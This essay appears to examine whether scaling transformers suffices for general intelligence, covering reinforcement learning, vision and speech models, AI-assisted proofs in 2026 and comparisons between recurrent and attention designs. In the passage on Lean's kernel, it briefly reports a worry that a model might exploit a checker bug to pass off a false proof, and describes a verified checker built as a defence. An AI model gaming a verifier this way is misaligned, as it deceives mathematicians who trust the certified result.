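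Experiments have given mixed results on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In one, researchers found that the model without reinforcement learning could usually solve a problem that the trained model could solve, if they gave it up to about 1,000 attempts. Researchers at Nvidia reported that the trained model solved some problems that the original model never did, however often it tried.

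Byrnes replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without teaching it any new kind of step. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the original model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1^20, which is effectively zero. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 95 percent per step, the chance becomes 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. He cautioned, though, that these studies used open models that are now out of date.

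He also measured each stage by how many times it doubles the chance of success. In his invented example, imitation raises the chance from about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, or 322 doublings. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 percent, or about 10 more doublings.

The trouble with this measure is that some information matters far more than the rest. One commenter contrasted knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for with the ability to reason, which might take very little information to improve. Another asked why companies would spend so much compute on reinforcement learning if it contributed so little. One of Byrnes's headings had said that reinforcement learning contributes much less to capabilities per hour of computing, and he reworded it to refer only to information.

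That concession weakens his argument more than he seems to think. If the secret of human intelligence fits in a small part of the genome, then a little of the right information can matter more than an enormous amount of knowledge, and he can't dismiss reinforcement learning because it adds only a little information.

Byrnes's better argument is that reinforcement learning on language models has so far produced nothing comparable to AlphaZero, even in mathematics. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, started from nothing and in 72-hour training runs surpassed what chess and Go players had worked out over centuries. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Byrnes wrote that mathematicians who study the result learn something new in the way one learns a stranger's name, because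 it fits into concepts they already have. By contrast, a teenager who works her way from a first course in number theory to the research frontier has to spend years acquiring new concepts.

A commenter replied that most mathematical discoveries rearrange familiar ideas. Byrnes accepted this for small steps, but said that over 200 years such steps built whole fields that nobody could have understood at the start. The distinction is fair, but it sets a very high bar, since few human mathematicians have built a field either.

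### Sutton, LeCun and Chollet

Richard Sutton doesn't think language models have followed his bitter lesson. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argued that learning from human data is approaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science. They want agents that learn over months or years from the consequences of their actions, with rewards such as a person's heart rate or exam results instead of a human judge's opinion. That year, Sutton told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He expects an agent to need separate parts to choose actions, judge how well things are going, work out the current situation and predict what an action will lead to. He wants all of them to be general, with no special knowledge built in.

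Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, also lists abilities he wants machines to have. They include lasting memory, planning, and a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and how an action would affect it. He thinks that predicting every word or pixel is the wrong way to learn a world model, since most details can't be predicted. He and colleagues at Meta tested an alternative in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a system on over a million hours of internet video to predict missing parts as abstract features instead of pixels. After training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. But V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so LeCun's complaint is more about what networks learn to predict than about their architecture.

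François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. He thinks the main thing transformers lack is a search through possible programs. In his 2025 talk *How We Get to AGI*, he distinguished intuition, which judges how similar things are, from reasoning, which finds an exact structure that two problems share. He thinks transformers are good at intuition, but that reasoning requires this search. There are far too many programs to try them all, so he wants a neural network's intuition to guide the search. The transformer, or something like it, would remain as half of the system.

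Others share the general worry, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. But these eminent doubters disagree about what is missing, so their shared doubt is weaker evidence than it seems. Byrnes and Chollet each expect one big missing piece, while Sutton and LeCun expect several. Byrnes would replace language models, whereas Chollet would keep the network and add to it. If Chollet or LeCun is right, the scaling view needs an addition, but calling that addition a missing core may be too strong.

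### What would count against it

Byrnes says that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't and never will. He admits that he finds it hard to turn this into predictions. He is confident that language models won't invent technology centuries beyond ours and colonise the galaxy, but nobody can check that soon.

Byrnes's predictions in the 2025 essay are easier to test. He said that language models would never be able to found and grow that billion-dollar company by themselves, even if developers added images, reinforcement learning or tools. He also expected them to remain research aids, like search engines or code editors, and not to become autonomous researchers. The second prediction already looks doubtful. In the discussion that year, a reader who worked with mathematics reported that OpenAI's o3 model gave a faulty proof more than 95 percent of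 the time when asked for anything non-trivial. Less than a year later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had been open since 1946. People still chose the problem, but the model did more than a search engine or code editor can.

A sharper test would be a subject that people have written almost nothing about but where answers can be checked automatically. Byrnes wrote in 2026 that he knew of no language model that had mastered such a subject, and that the question was open. The argument from imitation would be much weaker if a transformer developed a large body of its own concepts there that took experts years to study. A transformer that learned to talk from roughly as many words as a child hears would also count against his view, because it would remove the clearest sign that brains have a better algorithm.

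These tests work only if people agree beforehand on what a language model is. In December 2024, for example, o3 scored about 76 percent on Chollet's original ARC puzzles, which earlier language models had mostly failed. Chollet accepted the result as a breakthrough and guessed that the model was searching through programs written in ordinary language. If so, the ingredient he thought was missing had appeared in a system built on a transformer. Whether that is a victory for scaling or for program search depends on whether o3 counts as a language model.

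Byrnes's view would gain support if a working algorithm based on the cortex outperformed language models with much less compute. He doesn't expect any warning signs, since he thinks such a program would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished, so the lack of such an algorithm can't count much against him. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) repeated that the cortex's algorithm is different from language models and more powerful, so a year and a half of rapid progress hasn't changed his mind.

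## Whether one architecture covers language, images, code and mathematics

Before 2017, engineers built different kinds of network for different kinds of data. Image programs used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture to find local patterns such as edges. AlphaGo Zero used one too, since a Go board is a bit like a small picture. Transformers now do much of this work. Their spread is the main evidence for broad reach, the claim that one mechanism can serve many domains, and all four positions have to account for it. How much it supports any of them depends on how much of each system is a transformer and whether the successes are independent evidence.

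### From translation to general text and code

In 2018, OpenAI and Google each built a language model from one half of the 2017 translation design. OpenAI's first GPT model used the half that writes and learned to continue text, while Google's BERT used the half that reads and learned to fill in hidden words. After training on large amounts of ordinary writing, both needed only a little extra training for a particular job, such as answering questions or judging whether a review was favourable. Previously, researchers had often designed a separate network for each job.

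Code came next, and it required training on a great deal of code but no change to the architecture. In 2021, OpenAI took a GPT model with 12 billion parameters and trained it further on public code from GitHub. The resulting model, Codex, solved about 29 percent of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt. GPT-3, which was almost 15 times as large, solved none of them.

### Images as sequences of patches

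Code is an easy test of breadth because it is already text. A picture has to be turned into a sequence first, and the obvious way is to treat each pixel as a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels would then have 50,176 tokens. Attention compares every token with every other, so each head in each layer would make about 2.5 billion comparisons. OpenAI's Image GPT worked on pixels in 2020, but only after OpenAI had shrunk the pictures and reduced the number of colours.

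Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, found a cheaper way. Their Vision Transformer cuts the picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. If the picture is H pixels high and W wide, and each patch is P pixels on a side, the number of patches is:

N = HW / P²

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, split into patches of 16 by 16, has 50,176 / 256 = 196 patches, in 14 rows of 14. Each head then makes about 38,000 comparisons, roughly 65,000 times fewer than if it compared individual pixels.

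A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel can be written as a list of 768 numbers. The model multiplies this list by a table of learned numbers to get a vector, then adds more learned numbers for the patch's position. It also puts one extra token at the front, and a small network predicts the picture's category from that token's final vector. Everything in between is a standard transformer, and two of the model's three versions take their number of layers and vector length from BERT.

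The designers built almost no knowledge of pictures into the network. They put in knowledge of two-dimensional space by hand only when they cut pictures into patches and when they adjusted the position numbers for pictures of a different size. With 14 patches to a row, patch 15 is directly below patch 1, but the position numbers don't contain this information when training starts, so the network has to learn it.

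The network needed more data to make up for this. It scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million images, but matched or beat the best convolutional networks when trained on Google's 303 million labelled photographs. Sutton's bitter lesson predicts this outcome, though Hanson could point out that the network still had to get the knowledge from those photographs.

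The Vision Transformer also differs from GPT in its training objective. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the Transformer architecture but mostly trained it to classify labelled images rather than to predict the next token.

### Speech, proteins and chess

Speech recognition needed only a different front end. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, turns 30 seconds of sound into a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Two small convolutional layers condense the chart into 1,500 vectors, which a transformer turns into text. Apart from the audio processing, the design is close to the 2017 translation transformer, with sound in place of the source sentence. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings.

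Protein structure needed a much more specialized design. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It relies heavily on attention, but DeepMind added parts made for this one problem. Some layers compare the protein with related sequences from other species. Others update the estimate for each pair of amino acids using a third, because the distances among the three must be consistent. A final module handles positions and rotations in space.

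Researchers at Meta later replaced one of these parts, the comparison with related species, with an ordinary transformer that had learned to fill in hidden amino acids, much as BERT fills in hidden words. Their system was much faster but generally less accurate, and it still used a module like AlphaFold's to work out the final shape. AlphaFold 2 therefore looks a lot like what Hanson expected, a general tool inside a complicated system.

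In 2024 DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on ten million chess games, using Stockfish to score the possible moves. The transformer played online at about grandmaster level without searching ahead. But it learned from Stockfish's scores, which depend on extensive search, so this is better evidence that the architecture can store chess skill than that it can discover it.

### Similar curves in different media

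In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the scaling laws for text also held for images, video, pictures paired with captions, and solutions to mathematics problems. They trained transformers to predict each kind of data one token at a time. In every case the loss fell towards a floor as a power of model size or compute, the same form as for text.

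The curves had the same shape, but their floor and the speed at which they approached it differed between media. The rate at which the best model size grew with the compute budget came closest to being the same across media. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, models with a billion parameters were already close to the floor, which means they predicted these images almost as well as anything could.

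Similar curves existed before transformers were common. In 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported that error fell as a power of the amount of data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using older kinds of network. Such curves therefore seem to be a property of training neural networks on a lot of data. This slightly favours the scaling view over the many-pieces view, since one method of learning behaves alike in very different fields, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the transformer is special.

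### One design or one trained network

Whisper, which transcribes speech, and the Vision Transformer, which classifies images, share a design but no parameters, and neither can do the other's task. A single trained network with many skills is better evidence than a reused design for Yudkowsky's claim that a mind able to do biology could also learn many other jobs.

DeepMind made an early attempt in 2022 with Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. To turn everything into tokens, DeepMind handled words and image patches in the usual way, gave each button press its own token and rounded each joint movement to one of 1,024 values. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of its 604 control tasks.

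Most of those experts were other programs that DeepMind had trained separately for each task, and Gato learned by imitating them. So Gato showed that one network can hold many skills, but not that it can acquire them by itself. Its earlier training helped it learn several new tasks faster but didn't help on an Atari boxing game, probably because the game looked so unlike everything else it had learned from.

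Later companies mostly started with text and added other media. They call a model "natively multimodal" if it learns several media in the same network during pretraining, instead of having vision added afterwards. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, mixed text and image tokens from the start of pretraining. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, from the same year, takes in text, images, sound and video. The label is fairly loose, though. In January 2026 Moonshot AI used it for Kimi K2.5, which it had made by continuing to pretrain an existing language model on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images.

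### What stays specialised

Multimodal models rarely take in raw pixels or sound. Llama 4 uses an encoder, a network that Meta trained separately to turn images into vectors the main model can use. The encoder in Kimi K2.5 has about 400 million parameters, or 0.04 percent of the main model's roughly one trillion, and it is also a transformer that works on patches. Input encoders are therefore a small exception to the claim that one architecture works across many domains.

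Most picture and video generators learn by diffusion. Trainers add random noise to a picture and teach a network to remove it, and the finished system makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. The first successful diffusion systems used convolutional networks. In 2022, William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced the convolutional network with a transformer that works on patches, and in 2024 OpenAI's video generator Sora used patches that also extend through time. The architecture is the same as in a language model, but the training method is different, so diffusion should probably count as an additional insight. It may not be necessary, since OpenAI said in 2025 that the image generator in GPT-4o produces pictures in sequence, as a language model produces text.

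Robot control systems often use a separate module for movement, but Google's RT-2, from 2023, wrote the robot's movements as ordinary text tokens. Its largest version could choose only one to three movements a second. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence attached an action module of 300 million parameters to a vision-language model of about 3 billion. The module learns by a method related to diffusion and produces smooth movements at up to 50 steps a second. RT-2 suggests that a separate module isn't strictly necessary, and that engineers add one mainly for speed and precision. Robotics remains a weak area under both designs.

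The transformer architecture covers text, code, written mathematics and image understanding, and often a single trained network handles them all. In systems for protein structure, video and robot control, the transformer is better described as one component.

In each of these fields, the transformer learns how the words, patches or amino acids relate to each other, which researchers used to design by hand. In AlphaFold 2, researchers still designed a good deal of this. A defender of the many-pieces view could add that sharing a component proves little, since nearly every program in engineering multiplies matrices and nobody concludes that engineering has one simple secret. But the transformer does more than matrix multiplication, because it takes over much of the design work that was specific to each field.

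### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics once seemed to need specialised systems. In 2024 DeepMind used two of them to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One had learned to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and the other was built for geometry. A year later OpenAI and DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard with versions of their general language models, which wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Three results in 2026 went far beyond school mathematics and relied on a general model to different degrees.

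The clearest case is the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had found a grid of n points with slightly more than n pairs one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement could keep exceeding n by a factor of n^c, for any fixed c > 0, as n grows. In May 2026, a model disproved this. The mathematician Will Sawin later worked out an explicit exponent, showing that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^1.014 pairs. The extra factor, n^0.014, is tiny and reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹, but the conjecture ruled out any such gain.

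OpenAI (2026) described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem or given it extra software for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI was testing its models on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. The proof also needed knowledge from outside geometry. Erdős's grid is related to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, a subject that few people working on the geometry of points would have thought to use. A program made only for geometry probably wouldn't have included that subject.

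By contrast, the model had a lot of help from software in the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so the task was to translate a known argument into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that dozens of copies of a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, did this in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. It also reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond one line stating the goal.

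The first attempts failed, though, because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform made for this kind of work. It maps which theorems depend on which others, so that each agent can tell what to prove next, and it stores a plain description of every theorem so that other agents can find and reuse it. The model was general, but besides using this platform, the agents built on earlier human work, including Lean's main library of mathematics and a blueprint from Imperial College London.

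The platform seems to have mattered more than the size of the budget. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three ordinary paid subscriptions and the same platform to formalise another well-known theorem about prime numbers in three days. This gives Hanson's view some support, since a better way of organising the work turned a failure into a success, and Anthropic reports no change to the model.

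The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest of the three to classify. It is the claim that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later.

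Anthropic's own account covers an earlier attempt, in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new related result. An expert, Alpöge, steered the successful attempt. He has said that he brought together the starting ideas and chose the setting, and that Claude then outpaced him. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), *Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's months of guided work with hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

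In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) wasn't sure how much of the success came from Alpöge's skill with AI and how much from better models and more compute, but guessed some of both. The proof is therefore good evidence that a model and an expert can produce such a result together, but weaker evidence about what a general model can do alone.

All the Lean proofs relied on the kernel, a small program that tests each step against fixed logical rules and that nobody wants to replace with a transformer. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs in 2026, and some people began to worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. He hasn't seen one try this without being asked to. Even so, he wrote a new checker with a formal proof of its reliability, and the community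 used it on the Riemann proof along with several others.

Lean's kernel checks finished proofs, and Anthropic believes that writing Lean also helps Claude find new ones, because Claude can use partial proofs to test its guesses. This makes the kernel part of the system that does the mathematics, though it is very simple and was available long before the models that made such good use of it.

These successes may be weak evidence of how well models will do work that no program can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's opinion that the methods should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so that a model could solve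 the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky and Williams could both be right, since no program can check a wedding plan the way a proof checker checks a proof.

### Why four successes are not four pieces of evidence

Successes in language, code, mathematics and images are not four independent confirmations that one mechanism is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each success is twice as probable on the few-insights view as on the many-pieces view. If the successes were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, and a person who began at even odds would end up 94 percent confident in the few-insights view.

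But the successes aren't independent. The web pages a model learns English from also contain programming tutorials, answers to questions about code, and mathematics textbooks. GPT-3 learned some arithmetic from general text before anyone trained a model specifically for arithmetic. Once a transformer has learned language from the web, some success with code and written mathematics is likely on either view, so that success should move the odds much less. The table keeps the first ratio and makes each later one depend on the successes before it. These numbers are also invented.

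| Success | Probability on the few-insights view | Probability on the many-pieces view | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Code, given language | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Written mathematics, given language and code | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Images, given the other three | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 |

The combined ratio is 2.0 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.6, or about 4.6, which moves a person from 50 to 82 percent. That is still a meaningful shift, but most of it comes from language and images. Images keep a higher ratio because photographs aren't text, and the Vision Transformer learned from them with almost no change to the Transformer's design.

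Transformers' successes in different fields are also linked by how researchers choose what to try. After transformers worked for language, chipmakers and programmers spent years making them faster and easier to train. People then tried them on nearly everything, and few published the failures. The number of fields that use transformers therefore partly reflects how much effort went into transformers.

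Proteins are the most independent case, because the sequences came from evolution and having read the web doesn't help a network with them. But AlphaFold 2 is also the system to which the builders added the most components by hand, which weakens its support for the few-insights view. Someone who held the many-pieces view in 2008 would not have found it very surprising.

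## Whether other architectures do as well as transformers

The spread of transformers shows that one design can work in many fields, but another might have worked equally well. If a quite different network does as well with the same data and compute, then attention, the transformer's most distinctive part, probably isn't the insight that explains its success. The best places to check are images, where convolutional networks came first, and text, where several teams have replaced attention with methods that need less compute.

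### Convolutional networks and Vision Transformers

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared transformers with convolutional networks when they introduced the Vision Transformer in 2020. They trained six Vision Transformers, seven ResNets (the standard convolutional networks of the time) and five mixtures of the two on a Google dataset of 303 million photographs, then measured how well each network did on other image tasks. Averaged over five datasets, the Vision Transformers needed 2 to 4 times less compute than the ResNets to reach the same performance. The mixtures did slightly better than pure Vision Transformers at small sizes, but the difference vanished in larger networks.

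*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) found surprisingly little evidence for many researchers' conclusion that convolutional networks couldn't keep up at scale. One reason is that many papers had compared Vision Transformers with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet. The Google DeepMind team instead used NFNets, a convolutional family that came out at about the same time as the Vision Transformer. They kept the architecture unchanged and adjusted only simple settings, such as the learning rate.

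They trained these networks on about 4 billion labelled photographs, using up to 110,000 core hours on TPU-v4, one of Google's AI chips. They then briefly trained them further for ImageNet, a standard test of naming the main object in a photograph. The table compares their best network with Vision Transformers from earlier papers, for which they estimated the training time on the same chips.

| Network | Type | TPU-v4 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
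|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | About 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Vision Transformer | About 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Vision Transformer | About 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Vision Transformer | About 280,000 | 90.45% |

The most accurate Vision Transformer used about two and a half times as much compute as the NFNet and scored 0.05 percentage points higher. The other two Vision Transformers used about the same compute as the NFNet and scored slightly lower. The compute comparison depends on the hardware, though. The team had optimised NFNets for TPU-v4, and on the previous generation of chips the NFNet would have taken longer than either of the two lower-scoring Vision Transformers.

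The results are best read as a tie between the architectures, with data and compute mattering much more than the choice of design. The best reported score for an NFNet trained only on ImageNet was 86.8 percent, so the extra training added more than three points.

### A running summary instead of comparisons

The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons in each head. The model must also keep the key and value of every earlier token in memory while it writes.

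A recurrent network reads the text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, called a state, which it updates at every token. The work per token therefore doesn't grow with the length of the text. The LSTM, an older recurrent design that falls further behind the transformer as compute grows, has to finish one token before it can start the next, so it makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once.

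Newer recurrent designs get around this with a linear update, in which each step multiplies the old state by one quantity and adds another. Two such steps in a row can be combined into a single step of the same kind, so processors can work on different chunks of a text at the same time and join the results afterwards.

RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM are well-known designs that keep a state and update it with each token, and they differ mainly in how they update it. Mamba is a state-space model, a type of network whose equations come from the study of systems that change over time. In Mamba, each new token affects how much of the old state the network keeps. xLSTM is a modernised LSTM.

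In the simplest version, called linear attention, the network stores a token by multiplying its value v by its key k and adding the result to the state S. It reads the state by multiplying it by a query q:

S(new) = S(old) + v kᵀ, output = S q

Suppose keys are pairs of numbers and values are single numbers, so the state is also a pair. The network stores the value 5 for a chicken under the key (1, 0) and the value 2 for a road under the key (0, 1). The state is then (5, 2), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5 for the chicken. If the text then mentions a farmer with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10, the network adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) to the state, which becomes (11, 10). The chicken's query now returns 11, because the farmer's key overlaps with the chicken's and part of the farmer's value is added to the result. A pair of numbers has room for only two keys that don't overlap,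 so a third key always causes this kind of error.

Gated DeltaNet, a linear design used in several leading models of 2026, first computes what the state already returns for the new key, which here is 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. It then adds only the difference between 4.6 and the new value of 10, which is 5.4. The state becomes (8.24, 6.32), and the farmer's query returns exactly 10. The chicken's query returns 8.24, which is closer to the correct value of 5 than before but still wrong. The design also has a decay factor that fades old information.

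Real recurrent states are much bigger than a pair of numbers, but still small next to what attention stores. In one model with 7 billion parameters, each recurrent layer's state is about 1 megabyte, while an attention layer reading 32,000 tokens in a comparable model stores 128 megabytes. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) call recurrent memory "fading" and attention's memory "eidetic". Attention keeps a separate entry for each token and can pick one out by giving it nearly all the weight, whereas a recurrent state has to blur some tokens together.

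### Comparisons on text

In the largest comparison of a purely recurrent design with the transformer, the recurrent design, xLSTM, had a lower loss at every compute budget, over almost five orders of magnitude. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models, with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, on the same text.

Beck and colleagues suggest that xLSTM has an advantage because recurrence takes less compute than attention, so the same compute can train a larger model. When they picked the best model size for each amount of compute, loss depended on size in nearly the same way for xLSTM and transformers, so xLSTM doesn't seem to learn more with each parameter.

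A model with a low loss can still have a poor memory, because predicting the next word rarely depends on recalling an exact detail from many pages earlier. In *Neural Attention Search Linear*, Deng, Winje and colleagues (2026) tested recall separately. They trained several models of about 800 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each, including a hybrid with about three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. The table gives their average accuracy on short commonsense questions and their scores, out of 1, on retrieval tasks from RULER, a test of finding information in long texts.

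| Model | Commonsense questions | Recall, 4,000 tokens | Recall, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.8% | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.0% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Mamba-2 | 51.4% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Hybrid | 51.5% | 0.47 | 0.02 |

The models perform almost equally well on the short questions, but the transformer and the hybrid recall about twice as much as the purely recurrent models from 4,000 tokens. They lose this advantage at 8,000 tokens, probably because all the models had trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens. The recurrent models handle the unfamiliar length better, though none of them does well.

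Commonsense questions are a poor test of memory. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a model that could look back only 16 tokens did well on them. They also converted two small transformers into versions with different numbers of full-attention layers. One such layer was enough to nearly match the original score on commonsense questions, but recall from long texts rose steadily with each layer they kept. Earlier papers had often reported that converted models without full attention were as good as the originals, but Li and colleagues point out that the evidence often came from tests with short inputs.

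Hybrids do better than either pure design in some comparisons. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid that closely matches Olmo 3, a transformer from the same institute. Three of every four layers in the hybrid use Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth uses full attention. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35 percent fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with 49 percent fewer.

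On RULER texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Some of this gap comes from a different method of adapting the model to long texts, as the hybrid scored 76.9 with Olmo 3's method. At 4,000 tokens, it was about three points behind Olmo 3.

However, three of every four layers in Olmo 3 attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, and these are the layers Merrill and colleagues replaced. Their result therefore shows that a running summary of the whole text is more useful than an exact record of the last few pages. It is weaker evidence that recurrence can replace full attention, which both models use in a quarter of their layers.

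### The designs of leading open models

Model builders have also moved toward mixing different kinds of attention or memory. Among the releases that Tan and colleagues could classify, none of the 6 from 2022 and 2023 did this, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026, up to late September. Their count includes models that combine full attention with attention limited to a window or to selected tokens, as well as models with recurrent layers.

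The leading open models usually keep full attention in a minority of layers. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) lists full attention in 16 of the 64 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Gated DeltaNet in the rest. Google's Gemma-4-31B has full attention in 10 of its 60 layers, and the others attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer.

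But some models don't follow this trend. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has full attention in half its layers, and K2-Horizon, which Tan and colleagues include among the 11 strongest open models of September 2026, has it in all of them. The Chinese company MiniMax started with a hybrid of linear and full attention, went back to full attention throughout, and then adopted a design in which most layers attend to only selected parts of the text. All 11 models can look up individual earlier tokens, so none is purely recurrent.

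Hybrids may need little full attention, even in the layers that still have it. Batista and colleagues limited many of these layers in six trained hybrids to the most recent tokens, the first 256 tokens and a few others chosen for their relevance to the current query. With the best settings, average accuracy on 21 tests with long inputs stayed within half a point of the original. The models still stored every key and value, because any of them might become relevant later. These models seem to need an exact record of the text, though they read only a small part of it at a time.

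### Converting a trained transformer

Chattopadhyay and colleagues at Amazon turned trained Qwen3 transformers into hybrids without retraining them from scratch. They tested each attention layer by restricting it to a window of 2,048 tokens. If performance on long inputs dropped sharply, the layer was probably fetching information from far back, so they kept it. They replaced the least sensitive layers with recurrent ones.

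The researchers kept much of the original network unchanged, including the small networks that follow each attention layer. The new recurrent layers also use query, key and value tables, so the researchers started them from the old tables. They trained the new layers to imitate the ones they replaced, then trained the whole model on ordinary next-token prediction.

The extra training for the 8-billion-parameter model took fewer than 150 billion tokens, about 0.4 percent of the 36 trillion used in its original pretraining. A 32-billion-parameter hybrid with half its attention layers replaced scored 3.8 points higher than the original on reasoning tests. But when the researchers gave the original the same extra training, it came within about 1 percent of the hybrid, so most of the gain came from the training. The main benefit of the new layers was to halve the memory the model needs while running.

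This is some evidence that the knowledge in a trained transformer doesn't depend closely on attention. It also supports Hanson's expectation that AI systems could pass on what they had learned, since most of the knowledge survived a change of architecture. But a converted model inherits what the transformer learned, so this result doesn't show that a hybrid could have learned the same things from scratch. Olmo Hybrid is better evidence for that, though at a smaller scale.

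### Why such different designs come out level

Smith and colleagues give the most general explanation. They think a network's performance depends mainly on its compute and data, as long as the network is expressive enough and gradients, which determine how training changes each parameter, pass through it stably. If they are right, the important insight is to train a large network of this kind by gradient descent, and the transformer is one of several designs that work.

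The tie on ImageNet supports this, as do the xLSTM results and the smooth loss curves that Baidu's researchers found with older networks in 2017. But the rivals in text share much of the transformer's design. Olmo Hybrid is a transformer with some of its layers replaced, and xLSTM alternates its recurrent layers with the kind of small network that follows attention in a transformer. These experiments show that builders can replace much of the attention, but don't test whether the rest of the design is equally replaceable.

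The recall results also suggest that the general recipe is incomplete, because a network that works with long texts seems to need an exact record of what it has read and a way to look things up in it. Attention provides both, and this may be its most lasting contribution. Adding this requirement to the recipe makes the list of insights one item longer, but the list is still far shorter than Hanson's thousands.

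This explanation supports the scaling view most, because it implies that further progress will come mainly from compute and data. It also fits the claim that a few discoveries are enough, although those discoveries would mostly be older than the transformer and wouldn't look much like Yudkowsky's theories of correct reasoning. The photographs mattered far more than the choice between attention and convolution, which partly supports Hanson's view that architecture contributes only a small part of a mind's ability.

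A second possibility is that all these designs share a bottleneck. On ImageNet, part of the bottleneck may be the test. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues scored two large Vision Transformers and two large convolutional networks on a version with cleaned-up labels, and all four got between 90.5 and 90.7 percent. A better network might score about the same as the others because the test has few photographs left that it would get right and they would get wrong.

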